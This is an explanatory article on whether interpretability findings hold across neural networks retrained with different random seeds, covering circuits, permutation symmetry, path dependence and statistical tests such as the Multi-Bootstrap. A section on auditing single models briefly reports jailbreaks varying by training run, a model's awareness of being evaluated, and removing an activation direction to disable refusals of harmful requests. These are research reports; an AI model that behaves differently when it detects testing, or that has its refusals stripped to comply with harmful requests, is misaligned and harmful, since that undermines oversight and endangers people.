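# Testing interpretability claims against variation between training runs

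## Seeds, training runs and explanations of a network

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network produces its outputs. A neural network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function does well on example data. Nobody writes the resulting computation by hand, so researchers have to study a trained network to learn how it works, and they usually study only one.

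Training a network involves random choices. Retraining it with only those choices changed may produce a second network that does the task as well as the first but works differently inside. An explanation that is correct for the first network may then fail for the second. Testing an interpretability claim against variation between training runs means repeating the analysis on retrained networks and measuring how much of the explanation carries over.

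### What a seed fixes

Computers draw "random" numbers from a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence with no visible pattern. The same seed yields the same sequence. According to *We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022), neural network software typically uses this sequence to set the starting weights and to group examples into minibatches, the small groups each used for a single adjustment of the weights. If training includes dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at every step, the sequence also determines which part.

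The recipe is everything about training except the seed: the architecture (the layout of the network), the data, the objective and settings such as the size of each adjustment. A run is one execution of a recipe with one seed, and "run" also refers to the resulting trained model. A retrained model comes from another run of the same recipe.

One example is the Pythia family of language models, networks trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs to the existing one at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The new runs used the same code, data and settings but different seeds for the starting weights and for the composition of the batches. The batch seed changes slightly more than the order of the data, because the software shuffles whole documents before packing them into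 training sequences of fixed length. A new seed therefore produces sequences that occur in no other run. Since the two seeds are separate, a researcher could also vary one and hold the other fixed, but that would measure only part of the spread between runs.

### Why the same seed can give a different network

Fixing the seed does not guarantee the same result, as Bethard warns. This is because computers round nearly every arithmetic result, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives a total of 100.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics processors (GPUs), the usual hardware for training, split long sums across thousands of parallel lanes, and the order in which they combine the partial sums can change from one execution to the next.

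Training runs are even harder to reproduce on a different machine. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU draw three different sequences from one seed, because each has its own generator. The same multiplication and addition may also round once on one machine and twice on another. The team set a single convention for each such operation and trained a language model, Open-1B, whose individual training steps anyone can replay bit for bit on different hardware, which ordinary training does not allow.

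Early in training, differences in the last digit are amplified. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), a study of image generators, cites earlier work by Summers and Dinneen in which a one-bit change to the starting weights led to a very different final model. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of an image classifier, altered one slightly, and trained both with exactly the same random choices. Altering a single weight at the start was enough to make the copies reach different solutions. The same alterations had far less effect once training was half a percent complete.

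In *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (2022), Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues measured the effects of seed and hardware randomness separately, using ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. When they fixed the seed but left the hardware noise in place, pairs of trained models disagreed on 14.68 percent of test images. When they removed the hardware noise and varied the seed, pairs disagreed on 14.89 percent. Average accuracy was about 76.6 percent in both cases. Two runs with the same seed on ordinary GPUs can therefore disagree about as much as two runs with different seeds. Deterministic software removes the hardware noise, but the added computing time depends on the network. On one GPU, training took 101 percent of the normal computing time for one architecture and 185 percent for another.

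### Kinds of explanation

Explanations of a network differ in which part of it they describe. A feature attribution covers only the input, scoring each part by its contribution to the output. Suppose a classifier rates the sentence "The acting was superb" as 95 percent likely to be positive, and the rating drops to 55 percent without the word "superb". A simple attribution method would give that word a score of 40 percentage points. Other methods use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as an input value changes slightly.

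The remaining kinds concern activations, the numbers that a network computes internally. Each neuron, or unit, produces one activation. To explain a neuron, a researcher might collect the images that produce its highest activations, find wheels in all of them, and label it a wheel detector. Some neurons are hard to label this way because they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to address this problem. An SAE takes a list of, for example, 768 activations and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary of many thousands. If one direction is active almost only on French text, researchers call it a feature for French. The SAE is also a trained network and has its own seed.

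A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes to predict each token's part of speech, among other properties. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, contain attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. For example, a previous-token head attends from each position to the token just before it. A circuit is a small set of components, often heads, said to carry out a particular behavior together. The standard example is the circuit for indirect-object identification, the task of completing a sentence like "Mary and John walked into a shop, and John handed a book to" with the name that occurs once, Mary. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes a head in mature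 Pythia models that lowers the score of the repeated name, which is one way a component can help produce the right answer.

Two kinds of experiment test whether a component matters. In ablation, the researcher replaces the component's output with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and records how much the behavior degrades. In patching, the researcher takes the component's output on one input, inserts it into the computation on another, and checks whether the answer changes to match the first input.

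He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, use patching to measure the size of a circuit. They take two sentences that differ only in which name appears twice, so that the correct next word is Mary in one and John in the other. Then they copy the outputs of a few heads, at the last token, from the John sentence into the Mary sentence. The patch succeeds if the model now ranks John above Mary. At their main threshold, a set of heads is sufficient if the patch succeeds on more than 90 percent of sentence pairs. The size of the circuit is the number of heads in the smallest sufficient set.

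### Why an index means nothing across runs

The obvious way to check such a result on a retrained model is to look up the same head there. This fails, for a reason that a hidden layer of three units already shows. Let each unit compute r(z) = max(0, z), and let the network be

y = 4·r(x) + 5·r(−2x) − 1·r(3x).

The first unit has incoming weight 1 and outgoing weight 4, and the third has incoming weight 3 and outgoing weight −1. Now exchange these two units, each together with both its weights:

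y = −1·r(3x) + 5·r(−2x) + 4·r(x).

Swapping the first and third units changes the incoming weights from (1, −2, 3) to (3, −2, 1). The output stays the same for every x because the swap only reorders a sum (for x = 2, both versions give 2). *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys this permutation symmetry along with many others. Three units allow six orderings, and a layer of n units allows n! (*Interfaces and Modules*, 2026). Attention heads can also be reordered without changing the output, because a layer adds up their contributions. GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI language model, has twelve heads per layer, so each layer has about 479 million equivalent orderings.

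The training recipe doesn't favor any ordering of the heads within a layer, so which head ends up with which function depends on the random initialization. A label like "head 5 in layer 3" is therefore meaningful only within one run. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) locates the previous-token head at head 0 of layer 2 in one ordinary run of a Pythia-sized model and at head 5 of layer 2 in another.

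He and colleagues found the same pattern in five runs of the GPT-2 small architecture. In every run, exactly one pair of heads was sufficient for the Mary-and-John task, and no two runs had the same pair of indices. Four of the pairs joined a head in layer 8 to one in layer 10, and the fifth joined a head in layer 8 to one in layer 9. Permutation symmetry predicts that head indices will vary within a layer, but it does not account for a change of layer, because layers act in sequence and reordering them generally changes the function the network computes. Head 7 of layer 8 appears in two of the five pairs, but the shared index is not evidence that it does the same thing in both runs.

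Researchers therefore match components by what they do. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compare heads by their attention patterns, the tables that record how strongly each token attends to each other token. These tables can be compared across models because every model reads the same text. Weights would be a poor basis for comparison even for two heads known to correspond, because one can transform one of the two weight matrices that set a head's attention pattern and compensate in the other without changing the pattern (*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, 2026). In some architectures, the way word positions are encoded limits which transformations leave the pattern unchanged.

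The evidence suggests that runs differ by more than a relabeling of units, so even a good matching may not make every explanation transfer. Kwok and colleagues reordered the units of their diverged copies to bring the weights as close together as possible, then averaged the two networks in varying proportions. If the copies had been relabeled versions of one solution, the averaged networks should have worked about as well as the originals. They worked much worse, and the reordering had not helped. A better matching method might still find an alignment that this one missed, though Kwok and colleagues consider this unlikely.

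### Three controls

Retraining is one of three checks that go by similar names and answer different questions.

| Control | What changes | What stays the same | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | The training seed, and so the learned weights | The recipe and the interpretability method | Does the explanation hold for other models from this recipe? |
| Use an untrained network | Random weights take the place of learned ones | The architecture and the interpretability method | Would the method give a similar result where training has taught nothing? |
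| Rerun the tool on a fixed model | The tool's own seed, or its sample of inputs | The model | How much of the result comes from the tool's random choices? |

Comparing training runs with each other does not replace comparing them with an untrained network. A probe might reach the same accuracy on ten retrained models and do nearly as well on an untrained network. The agreement among the ten would then be little evidence of what they learned in training. van der Wal and colleagues guard against this by comparing their probes with probes on the same models at step 0, before any training. The untrained network serves as a null model, which represents the case where the effect is absent.

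It is just as easy to confuse randomness in the model with randomness in the tool. If two retrained models yield SAE dictionaries that share half their features, the models may differ, or the SAE may return a different dictionary each time, even from the same model. Only rerunning the SAE on a fixed model can separate these explanations. Small prompt samples cause a similar problem. He and colleagues tested claims that a given number of heads suffices in fixed GPT-2 models, choosing claims that were false by half a percentage point. The false claims passed 38 percent of the time when tested with estimates from 100 prompts, and 16 percent of the time with estimates from 2,000.

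### One head or several

The same study also covers ten runs of Pythia-160m, a language model with 144 attention heads. Two of these runs, which differ only in the seeds for the starting weights and the data, are 99.1 percent and 97.0 percent accurate on the Mary-and-John task.

In the more accurate run, one head is sufficient, since patching it alone switches the model's preference on 99.4 percent of sentence pairs. In the other run, patching the best single head does so on 28.9 percent, and the smallest sufficient set that He and colleagues found has five heads. They tested all 144 heads on the same 1,000 sentence pairs in both models, so sampling error in the choice of prompts cannot explain the difference. The figure of five is less certain, because they ruled out every pair of heads but found larger sets through a search, which may have missed a sufficient set of three or four.

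A researcher with only the first model could have correctly reported that one of its attention heads performs the task, but no single head in the second model does so, at any index.

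## Which claims need a second training run

Whether the difference between those two Pythia models is a problem depends on what the researcher meant to claim. A model claim ("this model does X") is about one set of weights. A recipe claim ("this recipe produces models that do X") covers every model the recipe could produce, of which the researcher has usually seen one. A treatment claim ("treatment A changed X") is that a single difference between two recipes, such as an added dataset, caused the difference in their results. A paper's wording often leaves unclear which kind of claim is meant. For example, "an attention head copies the name" could be a model claim or a recipe claim.

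### What a retrained model can show

A second training run cannot refute a claim about one particular trained model, because the second run produces different weights. Agreement between the runs is only weak support for the claim, because a faulty method may give the same wrong answer on both. Only further experiments on the original weights can settle whether the claim is true.

Each training run is a new sample for testing a claim about a training recipe. One counterexample refutes a claim that the recipe always produces a result, but testing whether it usually does requires counting outcomes across runs. Retraining can also help find a wording of the claim that holds across runs. In many transformers, a few activation channels carry values far larger than all the others. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that the largest such channel in a small language model was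 number 207 under one seed and number 263 under another. These runs are consistent with the claim that the recipe produces a massive activation, but they contradict the claim that channel 207 carries it. They don't test other architectures or other data.

Treatment claims are the hardest to defend without a rerun. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model), acknowledges that its early comparisons all took the form "recipe A scored x, recipe B scored y, so B is worse." This assumes that recipe A would score x again, which the researchers had never checked. When they reran the training with only the seed changed, the variation between runs was about twice as large as the error usually reported for such comparisons.

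Claims about a model's internals can hold up across training runs. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) uses a language model's activations to score how fine-tuning shifts its bias concerning 24 social groups. One dataset moved the average score by 0.270 and another by −0.112, a gap of 0.38. The standard deviations across three fine-tuning seeds were 0.013 and 0.024, so the gap is about sixteen times the larger one. The seeds varied only the fine-tuning, so the shifts could differ in a model from another pretraining run (the long first stage of training).

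Other effects do not hold across training runs. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) examines whether a language model benefits from training on artificial data before ordinary text. With three seeds at 3 billion weights, the effect on each category of downstream task had the same sign in all three runs. But the effect on BLiMP, a test of grammatical judgment, ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points depending on the seed, so a researcher with one run could have reported either harm or benefit.

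Ablating a head is also a treatment, but the comparison is between a fixed model and an edited copy of it. No training happens between the two measurements, so there is no training noise to estimate.

### One case or a population

Much of the disagreement about retraining is about which of these claims interpretability research is trying to make. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, separates idiographic research, which characterizes an individual case, from nomothetic research, which seeks statements that hold for a population. In a nomothetic study, the models are a sample, and the researcher has to specify the population they come from. Trott thinks interpretability has nomothetic aims, although its experiments are on particular models. Trott grants that generalization would not be a concern if the field were idiographic,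 but replies that researchers who look for "universal" circuits are evidently still trying to generalize.

Trott's *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* gives an invented example in which a paper reports two "noun phrase heads", which connect adjectives to their nouns, at heads 1 and 2 of layer 4 in Pythia-14m. These head numbers don't predict where such heads would be in any other model, so saying that a second model has the same heads must mean something other than that the numbers match. Trott proposes five possible meanings, which he calls axes of correspondence.

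| Axis | What the two circuits share | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The job they do | Removing the noun phrase heads damages the same behavior in every run |
| Developmental | When they form in training | The heads appear after about 2 billion tokens in every run |
| Positional | Where they sit, in absolute or relative depth | The heads lie halfway through the layers in every run |
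| Relational | How they connect to other components | The heads lie in the layer just after the previous-token heads in every run |
| Configurational | Their geometry | The heads' weights occupy the same region of weight space in every run |

Induction heads do well on several of these. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the score of the token that followed it. Researchers have found such heads in models of many sizes, at similar points in training and at similar relative depths. By definition, they also work with a previous-token head.

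In Trott's own experiment, previous-token heads formed at consistent times across training runs but in varying places. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how Pythia-14m resolves ambiguous words, likewise found that the ability followed much the same course of development under every seed, but the layer containing the key heads varied.

Trott agrees that function is probably the only axis necessary for deciding whether two circuits are the same. He defends the other four as extra information, because two circuits that do the same job but form at different times differ in a way worth explaining. But five axes give a researcher five chances to find agreement, so a recipe claim is testable only if the researcher names its axis before anyone looks at the retrained models.

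A claim about what a training recipe produces also has to name a level of detail. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats finding what stays constant across seeds as a separate step from showing that a component matters and working out what it does. An algorithm may stay the same across seeds while the heads that carry it out change, in which case the claim should describe the algorithm. A more general description fits more runs but gives less detail about each.

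### Vestigial structure

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, has a different complaint about the analysis of finished models. In her 2023 essay *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient, she compares them to organisms. Some features of an animal have lost their function, like the human tailbone, or arose as side effects of something else. An observer who sees only the adult can easily invent a purpose for them.

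Saphra's best example is selective neurons in image classifiers, which respond strongly to one class of image, such as cats. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she recounts that classifiers performed better when researchers prevented these neurons from forming during training, even though the neurons look like parts the classifiers rely on. Later work traced the neurons to an early stage of training, after which the network no longer needed them.

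Ablation at the end of training does not always expose such cases. Suppose that switching off one neuron ruins a model's French. The neuron may specifically handle French, or it may interact so strongly with the rest of the network that disturbing it breaks many things, including French. Ablation also puts the network into a state that never occurred in training, where it may behave erratically for reasons unrelated to the neuron's normal function.

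Retraining with a new seed does not show whether a structure helps the network either. A vestigial structure can appear in every run, because every run passes through the same early stage. Ten retrained classifiers with many cat neurons would confirm the recipe claim that such neurons form, but not that they help. The experiment that settled this changed the recipe to suppress the neurons, so its conclusion is a treatment claim.

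Saphra's own proposal, which takes less compute, is to repeat the analysis on several checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. One of her studies needed both checkpoints and multiple seeds. Text classifiers that differed only in their seed fell into clusters that generalized differently, and she and her coauthors suspected that runs became trapped in one cluster or another. Alternatively, some runs might just have been slower to reach the better cluster. The checkpoints showed that the models most typical of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, though some others switched clusters.

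She grants that a finished model is enough for simple claims, such as that a neuron responds to a certain property or that some information remains accessible. In her account, variation between runs is a problem if researchers ignore it, but they can also use it as evidence, since a structure and a behavior that rise and fall together across many runs are probably linked.

Saphra also coauthored the fullest statement of this position, *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, in which Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that a science of AI should explain why training produces the models it does, and should be judged by whether it can predict, correct and eventually design the outcome of training. They object that most circuit studies cover one model, often at one checkpoint. They consider "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" the wrong level of description if another run would use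 a different neuron.

Averaging over seeds is a choice to treat whatever is peculiar to one run as noise, but some questions are about those peculiarities. Data attribution, the search for the training examples responsible for a behavior, can be done in two ways. One method imagines reshuffling the data and retraining, which gives an answer about the training procedure. Another holds the actual run fixed and works out how each example affected that particular model. Examples seen late in training have more influence, so the two answers can differ, and Biderman and colleagues complain that papers often confuse them.

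### The case for auditing one model

Someone deciding whether a deployed model is safe needs to know about that model in particular. A circuit that exists in no other run may still cause it to misbehave. Studying a retrained model could even mislead them. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found that which prompts defeat a model's safety training depends far more on its individual pretraining run than on its training data.

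Interpretability researchers already study questions about a single model. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. That work is about one product, so what other runs of the same recipe would have done is irrelevant to it.

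He and colleagues ran such an audit without any retraining. For seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion weights, they wrote down in advance claims of the form "some set of at most k heads is sufficient for this task". They then drew new prompt pairs one at a time, patched the heads and updated the evidence after each trial. In the basic form of their test, with a 5 percent allowance for error, a claim passes once an average over all possible mechanisms explains the data 20 times better than the best mechanism that would make the claim false. Of the 223 claims audited, 220 passed, each after 32 to about 45,000 trials.

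The same method worked on a safety mechanism. He and colleagues removed a single direction from the activations in five of the models. These models refused 65 to 91 percent of harmful requests before the removal and at most 1.4 percent after it. Certifying that such a direction exists took 120 to 200 trials per model.

Some of the certified claims differ between models, but each is correct for its own model. Recalling a country's capital takes exactly two attention heads in a model with 1.5 billion weights, and exactly three in both a smaller and a larger model of the same family.

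The auditor is right about the second training run, but a model claim has other requirements that more seeds do not meet. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal as their example. If changing some activations makes a model refuse, the experiment supports the claim that this intervention changes refusal under the tested conditions, but it does not establish that these activations are *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold against new jailbreaks. In a pilot survey of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that about half could be read as saying more than the evidence supports. The choice of method can matter as much. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), pairs of defensible analyses of one fixed model disagreed about its circuit nearly three quarters of the time.

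An audit also stops applying when the developer trains a replacement model. Automated tools might make that tolerable by mapping each new model as it arrives. Trott considers the objection that generalization would then be unnecessary. He replies that researchers would still need a vocabulary to describe all those maps, and that knowing what makes two models alike is itself a measure of progress. This is a good reason for scientists to care about generalization, but it doesn't give an auditor with one model to approve a reason to wait for evidence of it.

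### Missing seeds and the cost of making them

A researcher who wants to test a recipe claim may find no repeated training runs of a large enough model. Pythia's repeated runs stop at 410 million weights, and the largest model that He and colleagues audited is more than eighteen times that size. The other family often available for this purpose is older and no larger. The Mistral project released five runs each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, with 117 and 345 million weights, according to *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025).

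New training runs are expensive. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) describes replication with independent seeds as uncommon in comparisons of pretraining methods at its scale, and cites two recent comparisons at 1 to 8 billion weights that used a single run per method. The study of artificial pretraining data also used single runs for its main experiments because of the cost, and added seeds only for the configuration most important to its conclusions. Nobody will pay for ten training runs of a frontier model to check a circuit, because even one is a major investment.

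Trott answers that a question can matter even if it is hard to investigate. He adds that some studies need less than others. Comparing where attention heads are located takes several finished runs but no checkpoints, and Pythia and OLMo 2 already provide some of the material. These points are fair, but they offer little help with large models. Cost is a sound reason for not having run the test, but a single run still isn't evidence about a training recipe. A researcher who cannot afford a second run can still make a claim about the model they studied and say that it applies only to that model.

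### Path dependence

How much is lost by studying only one run depends on path dependence, the degree to which the details of training, especially early on, affect the final model. If path dependence is low, different runs reach the same solution, so one can represent the rest. But a single run is a poor guide to what its training recipe usually produces when path dependence is high, because small early differences then lead to different solutions.

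Kwok and colleagues' butterfly experiments suggest high path dependence, since changing a single weight at the start was enough to make two copies of a model diverge. Yang and Park (2026) studied such differences further in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They trained 278 small transformers, identical except for the seed, on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as a string of characters, so the models had to learn any map from the statements.

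Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model on a new task, computing the angle between two lines that join cities. Each training example used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, while the test examples mixed the two. The models' final pretraining losses were all within a 5 percent band, but their accuracy on the mixed examples ranged from 0.07 to 0.50.

To test whether the internal map was responsible, they trained two poor models to imitate a good model's activations. After fine-tuning, their accuracy rose to 0.28 and 0.27. Training them to imitate the good model's outputs instead left their accuracy at the bottom of the range. This is strong evidence that the runs had internal differences that affected their accuracy after fine-tuning but did not show in their pretraining loss. The evidence comes mainly from a toy world, though Yang and Park obtained a similar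 transfer between Pythia runs.

Their results also count against repeating only the fine-tuning. For most of the models they tested, changing the fine-tuning seed affected the outcome much less than changing the pretraining seed. Error bars from repeated fine-tuning can therefore be narrow even when results vary widely between pretraining runs.

Other evidence points the opposite way. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers from starting weights of different overall size. Under plain gradient descent with small steps, test accuracy ranged from 58.6 to 85.0 percent depending on that size, and training for 5,000 passes through the data left the gap essentially unchanged. The gap vanished under a well-tuned recipe, so whether training forgets its starting point depends partly on the recipe. However, the size of the starting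 weights is a training setting, not a random seed, and networks with equal accuracy may still have different circuits.

Path dependence also involves two separate questions: whether early structure lasts within a run, and whether finished runs resemble each other. The massive activation moved between channels until about step 5,000 and then stayed in one. The roles of attention heads can change later in training. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tracks the heads that make a verb agree with its subject. In Pythia-1b, two heads in layer 15 did nearly all of this work at first, but by step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and it remained so to the end. None of the models in the study had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at step 143,000. The five finished GPT-2 runs had five different pairs of heads, so such turnover does not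 always lead to one best solution.

A general verdict on path dependence therefore can't tell a researcher whether one run is enough. The training recipe may nearly fix when a circuit forms but leave where it forms to chance. A small sample can also miss a rare outcome. Only 15 of Yang and Park's 278 models reached an accuracy of 0.30 on the mixed examples. A researcher who had trained three of them at random would have had about an 85 percent chance of seeing none of the 15.

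## Building a statistical test from repeated runs

To use repeated runs as evidence for a claim, a researcher first has to work out what results to expect if the claim were false. The assumption that the claim is false is called the null hypothesis, and the spread of results it predicts is called the null distribution. A p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. For retrained models, the right null distribution depends on whether the claim is about a difference or a regularity.

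### Two meanings of "null"

If the claim is that a new dataset changed a model's score, the null hypothesis is that the dataset had no effect, and the spread between reruns is the null distribution. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports three training runs of one configuration, which scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a Greek reasoning benchmark. The largest effect measured between recipes was 6.3 points, less than the 7.7 points between the lowest and highest of these runs.

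If the claim is that every run of a training recipe develops a certain feature, the reruns are replications, and their agreement is the evidence. The null hypothesis is that they agree by chance. When a researcher searches thousands of features in another model for a match, the best candidate will look somewhat similar even if the two models have nothing in common. The chance-match baseline is how similar that best candidate would be by chance alone.

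Agreement between reruns cannot replace this baseline, because random directions might match just as well every time.

### Where the variation comes from

A score usually varies with the test item as well as with the run. Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, separate such influences by estimating variance components, the share of the total variance that each influence contributes. Their worked example concerns test sentences and training settings, but the same split applies to runs. Let Y be the score of run r on item i, μ the overall average, μᵢ the item's average over all runs and μᵣ the run's average over all items. Then

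Y = μ + (μᵢ − μ) + (μᵣ − μ) + (Y − μᵢ − μᵣ + μ).

The last term is the residual, which includes any tendency of one run to do unusually well on one item. Suppose the overall average is 70, an easy item averages 80, and a weak run averages 66. The item adds 10 and the run subtracts 4, so the run's expected score on that item is 76. If the actual score is 79, the residual is 3.

These parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the total. An average over R runs and N items has the variance

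σ²(run)/R + σ²(item)/N + σ²(residual)/(R·N).

Adding test items shrinks the second and third terms but not the run term. With only one run, the result contains the full run term, and the researcher cannot estimate it.

Hagmann and colleagues also compute a reliability coefficient, the share of total variance that comes from real differences between items. For a feature attribution, the items could be the words of a text, and a value near 1 would mean that largely the same words receive high attributions in each retrained model. Under one published guideline, values below 0.5 are poor and values above 0.9 are excellent.

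Comparisons between models often report only sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from testing on a limited number of items. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, add the variation between seeds. Underspecification is the condition in which a recipe can return models that score equally on held-out data and differ in other ways. Their standard error for the difference between models A and B satisfies

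SE² = SE²(items) + δ²(A) + δ²(B),

where δ is the standard deviation of a model's score across seeds. Let δ be 0.01 for both models. An unlimited test set brings the items term to zero but leaves a standard error of √(0.0001 + 0.0001), about 0.014. An observed advantage of 0.01 is then only 0.7 standard errors, and the chance that the other method is really the better one is about 24 percent.

The value of 0.01 comes from medical imaging studies with test sets of 16 to 188 cases. The residual term has not averaged out over so few cases, so seed variation may be smaller on a large test set, as Sanchez and colleagues expect.

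The same reasoning tells a researcher how many runs to plan for. To detect a true difference Δ between two recipes at the 5 percent level, with a 90 percent chance of success, each recipe needs about

n = 2·((1.96 + 1.28)·σ/Δ)²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. For the Greek benchmark σ is about 4.4 points, so the 6.3-point effect would take about 11 runs per recipe and an effect of 3.2 points about 40. The team could afford neither. Even these figures are rough, because three runs say little about σ. If scores follow a bell curve, a 95 percent confidence interval for σ runs from about 2.3 to 28 points.

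### Resampling runs and items together

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released 25 runs of BERT, an older Google language model. They also released the Multi-Bootstrap, a test that handles both sources of variation. A bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of a number by recomputing it many times on random resamples of the data. The Multi-Bootstrap starts from a table with one row per test item and one column per run.

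1. Draw as many rows as the table has, at random and with replacement, so that some items appear several times and others not at all.
2. Draw the columns in the same way.
3. Compute the score of each drawn run on the drawn items, and average over the runs.
4. Repeat this, for example 1,000 times.

The spread of the 1,000 averages reflects the limited number of both runs and items. To compare two recipes, the researcher computes the difference between their averages in each resample. The p-value is the fraction of resamples in which this difference has the opposite sign to the claimed one.

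If each model in one group descends from a model in the other, the researcher draws the same columns for both groups, so that differences between runs largely cancel out. Otherwise, the researcher draws columns separately for each group.

The team's example concerns gender bias in coreference, the task of deciding which noun a pronoun refers to. They trained small coreference classifiers on top of the BERT models and tested them on Winogender, a set of sentences about 60 occupations. They measured bias as the correlation, across occupations, between the classifier's gender preference and the gender balance in US labor statistics. The correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining seed.

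The treatment was to continue pretraining on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns. The average correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261. Each treated model started from one of the 25 originals, so a paired test was appropriate, and it gave p = 0.001.

Sellam and colleagues then tested whether using the altered text from the start of pretraining helps more. They trained 25 new models this way, and the correlation fell by a further 0.064. Resampling only the runs gave p = 0.005, resampling only the occupations gave p = 0.053, and resampling both gave p = 0.132. A researcher who treated the 60 occupations as fixed would have resampled only the runs and reported a significant improvement, even though it could easily be due to the choice of occupations.

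The same method can compare two individual runs. For five pretraining seeds, the team trained 25 more classifiers per seed. The average correlation was 0.368 for seed 0 and 0.571 for seed 1, a difference of 0.203 with p = 0.009. The columns in this test are classifiers rather than pretraining runs, so the result is about these two particular BERT models. The seed 1 model is more biased, and retraining the classifier does not remove the difference.

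This p-value needs caution because the team tested the pair after seeing that seed 1 stood out. Five seeds form ten pairs, and the standard correction for ten comparisons would raise the p-value to 0.09. All 25 runs together give better evidence that pretraining seeds matter. The average correlation per seed had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with only 0.05 for averages over random sets of five classifiers chosen regardless of seed.

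The Multi-Bootstrap also needs a fair number of runs, since the proof that it works assumes many runs and many items. With three runs, there are only 27 equally likely ways to resample them, and three of those select the same run every time. On average, the bootstrap then captures only two thirds of the variance due to runs.

### The rerun band

Many interpretability results are not scores for individual items. For example, measuring how much two models differ internally gives one number per pair of models. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) develops a test for this case in model diffing, the comparison of a base model with a version trained further. In model diffing studies, researchers usually compare one base model with one descendant and attribute the whole difference to the training method.

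The team used two SAEs, trained on the base model Qwen3-1.7B, to turn the activations at layers 14 and 22 into lists of active features. For each pair of a layer-14 feature and a layer-22 feature, they multiplied the two activations and averaged the product over 500 passages of text. The 10,000 pairs with the largest averages are the edges of a "co-activation graph". Every model goes through the same two SAEs, so an edge refers to the same pair of features in every graph. This works because all the models descend from one base. Separately pretrained models would need their features matched first.

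The similarity of two graphs is their edge Jaccard, the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Displacement is one minus this value:

D = 1 − |E ∩ E′| / |E ∪ E′|.

If two graphs of 10,000 edges each differ by x swapped edges, D equals 2x/(10,000 + x). A displacement of 0.036 therefore means about 183 edges were swapped.

The rerun band is the range of displacements between runs of the same recipe. Four runs form six pairs, so the band comes from six displacements. The test compares the band with the contrasts, which are the displacements between the base model and each run. A contrast is outside the band if it is larger than every displacement between two runs.

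### How much k runs can certify

A contrast outside the band suggests that training had an effect beyond the variation between runs, but the number of runs limits how strong this evidence can be. Chen and colleagues derive this limit from exchangeability, the assumption that the base model behaves like one more run, so that shuffling the labels "base" and "run 1" through "run k" does not change any probability.

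A model is the odd one out if it is farther from every other model than any two of the others are from each other. If all k contrasts are outside the band, the base model is the odd one out.

At most one model can be the odd one out. Suppose A and C both were, and take any third model G. Then A would be farther from G than C is, and C would be farther from G than A is, which is a contradiction. Under exchangeability, each of the k + 1 models has the same chance of being the odd one out. These chances add up to at most 1, so each is at most 1/(k + 1).

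With four runs, the test can establish no better than p ≤ 1/5, even if all four contrasts are far outside the band. Reaching 0.05 takes nineteen runs, with every contrast outside the band. If the researcher looks at a single contrast, the limit is the slightly weaker 1/k. Counting the six displacements among four runs as separate observations would suggest 1/7, but exchangeability of the runs does not justify that figure.

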